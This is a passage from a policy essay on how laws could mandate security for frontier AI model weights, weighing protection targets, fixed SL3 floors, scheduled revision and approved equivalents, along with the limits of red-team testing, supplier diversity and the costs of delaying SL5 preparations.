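| Approved equivalents | Confidential computing, or another measure that an assessor judges as strong |

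A mandate that sets a protection target adapts most easily, because a developer can replace an outdated defence without anyone amending the law. Inspectors would simulate attacks to test whether a developer meets the target, as they do at nuclear plants. They could realistically simulate an attack by a crime syndicate, since a well-funded team of professional testers has roughly comparable skills.

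It is much harder to prove that a top-tier attacker would fail. Suppose a test team as capable as the real attacker fails in ten independent attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its chance of success could still be as high as 26% per attempt. To rule out anything above 5%, the team would have to fail 59 times in a row. No regulator could afford 59 operations with budgets approaching $1 billion, and a cheaper team's failure is weak evidence about a stronger attacker. Testers also cannot lawfully threaten an engineer's family or secretly alter the designs at a chip factory.

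Regulators can get more from a small testing team by giving it a head start, such as an employee's account or an undisclosed software flaw. RAND already assumes in its benchmarks from SL3 upwards that attackers have unexpected access, and its SL4 benchmarks include both automated and manual attempts to remove the weights. Such tests show which layers fail but cannot establish that a whole system would hold. The testing methods are also unfinished. Specifications for top-tier testing came second in Gekker and colleagues' ranking by cost-effectiveness, and *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, lists SL5 testing frameworks among the work still to do.

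A fixed floor avoids this difficulty by starting with what companies can already achieve. The ratings that Faisal reports put the two leading developers at about SL3, and RAND's experts broadly accepted the measures at that level. A law requiring SL3 would therefore lock in few doubtful measures. It could require higher levels later, on set dates or when models reach set capabilities.

Companies may treat the required minimum as enough, stopping at SL3 and lobbying to postpone the next level. If the deadline for that level arrives before the necessary chips are available, the regulator must either halt development or grant a general waiver. RAND's SL4 benchmark handles this problem by requiring confidential computing "when available", but a developer could keep claiming that it was not yet available, so someone else would have to decide when it is.

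A fixed deadline can also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5. Tying the requirements to AI capability would match the danger better than a calendar date. But a company might reach the trigger with no time left to build the security required at the next level, so the phase-in would have to start some way below the dangerous level of capability.

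Scheduled revision makes a standards body reconsider its list at fixed intervals. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators and standards bodies may be able to specify security requirements effectively by drawing on the national security community. But official bodies have moved slowly so far. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 for overlays to protect AI systems and is still developing them under a new name. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, offers only basic recommendations.

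Parts of a standard also go out of date at different speeds. The SL5 draft relies on a 1992 government document for protection against eavesdropping on the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly within a few years. A single revision timetable would either reopen settled questions too often or leave the newest measures in place too long. Frequent revision would also make companies hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a site that might fail the next version.

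Even old rules about buildings may need to change for AI. The draft takes its construction requirements from a 2010 directive on rooms for handling intelligence, which Thiergart and colleagues think may need updating for SL5. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value and are targets for both states and sophisticated insiders.

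Under the last design, a company may replace a listed measure with an approved equivalent, as merchants can under the payment card rules. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes this approach when it recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework "or an approximate equivalent" for protecting unreleased weights. It points to published tables that match controls across frameworks. These tables help a company avoid duplicating work, but controls with similar descriptions may not stop the same attacker.

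For example, the SL5 draft calls for AI chips to protect themselves even if an attacker controls the host computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the host. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks. An assessor working from product descriptions might still accept the chips because they offer confidential computing.

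A test suite can mislead in the same way. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released an open standard that keeps weights encrypted until a customer's computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the public version passes all 91 of its checks on made-up evidence, without verifying a real AI chip. OPAQUE ran the exchange on real hardware separately. The checks confirm only that the software's logic works, so a law that accepted them as proof of security would certify machines nobody had examined. The system also cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that a thief has extracted from the chip.

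The designs work better together. A law could list the mature controls up to SL3, allow equivalents that pass a practical test, and set protection targets for SL4 and above. An assessor would still have to judge whether security for the most dangerous models reaches SL5, because no list or test can yet establish that.

### Whether common rules spread common flaws

If every developer has to install the same product, one flaw in it could expose them all. This is a serious objection to a control list that names products. A protection target largely avoids this problem, as does a list that specifies functions and lets companies choose their suppliers.

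The danger is also different for weights than for most other assets, because a thief who needs only one of several near-equal models has more chances to succeed when developers use different security products. Suppose five developers hold such models, and each relies on a product with a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a thief will find. If they all use different products and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one developer is exposed is about 23%. If they all use the same product, the chance is 5%, but a flaw would expose all five.

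A product that guards every frontier model is a more valuable target, however, so attackers would work harder to break it. If their extra effort raised the chance of finding a flaw above 23%, the common product would be worse for the public even in this case. It would also be worse if the models differed, because a thief would then gain more from stealing all five than from stealing one.

Variety within each developer is more clearly useful. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between facilities. If each device has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. With two copies of the same device, the chance would stay at 5%. The rule works only if the suppliers are independent in practice, since two brands may contain the same chip or software library. NIST also warns that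 a more varied system is harder to manage and may lead to mistakes.

Some parts may have few suppliers. Where the market is too narrow, the draft allows other precautions against supply-chain attacks instead. A regulator could not create variety among AI chips by requiring it, but could avoid reducing that variety by not naming brands in the rules.

### What it costs to wait

If a mandate is delayed until security practice matures, companies will keep ordering chips and building data centres in the meantime. Designers must include protections such as isolated memory before they send a chip's final design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want labs to put these features into their purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed. A lab that waits until the chips are on sale has to accept whatever protections they have or wait for a later generation.

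Suppose legislators wait for a tested SL5 facility, one appears at the end of 2028, and a new data centre takes three years to build. The first site built to comply with the law would open at the end of 2031. A lab that automated its research in 2028 would have operated without that protection for three years, and its competitors would have filled their existing buildings with equipment that might be hard to move.

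Preparing for SL5 can be worthwhile even if nobody is sure it will be necessary. Suppose isolation and shielding add $100 million to the cost of building a data centre, and replacing the site later would cost $1 billion. Including them is then worthwhile if the chance of needing them there exceeds 10%. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the delay and assumes that the builders install the right protection. The SL5 draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a company could spend the $100 million and still have to rebuild.

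A law could limit this risk by at first requiring only what almost any later version would use, such as controlled entrances, separate rooms for weights and requests for security features in contracts with chipmakers. It could wait to set the exact shielding and data limits until prototypes provide evidence. The Task Force is developing mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, and the planned work listed by MATS includes measuring researchers' productivity on an isolated network. Those measurements would help settle how much SL5 slows research, which is now mostly a matter of opinion.

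Companies also can't prepare for some parts of SL5 alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a leading state, and the strongest approved encryption devices are available only to the US government and its contractors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some of the strongest protections for research methods might need government support and years of preparation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting and facilities, so that the country can adopt SL5 if it becomes strategically important. If Congress required SL5 without providing this help, developers could be unable to comply.
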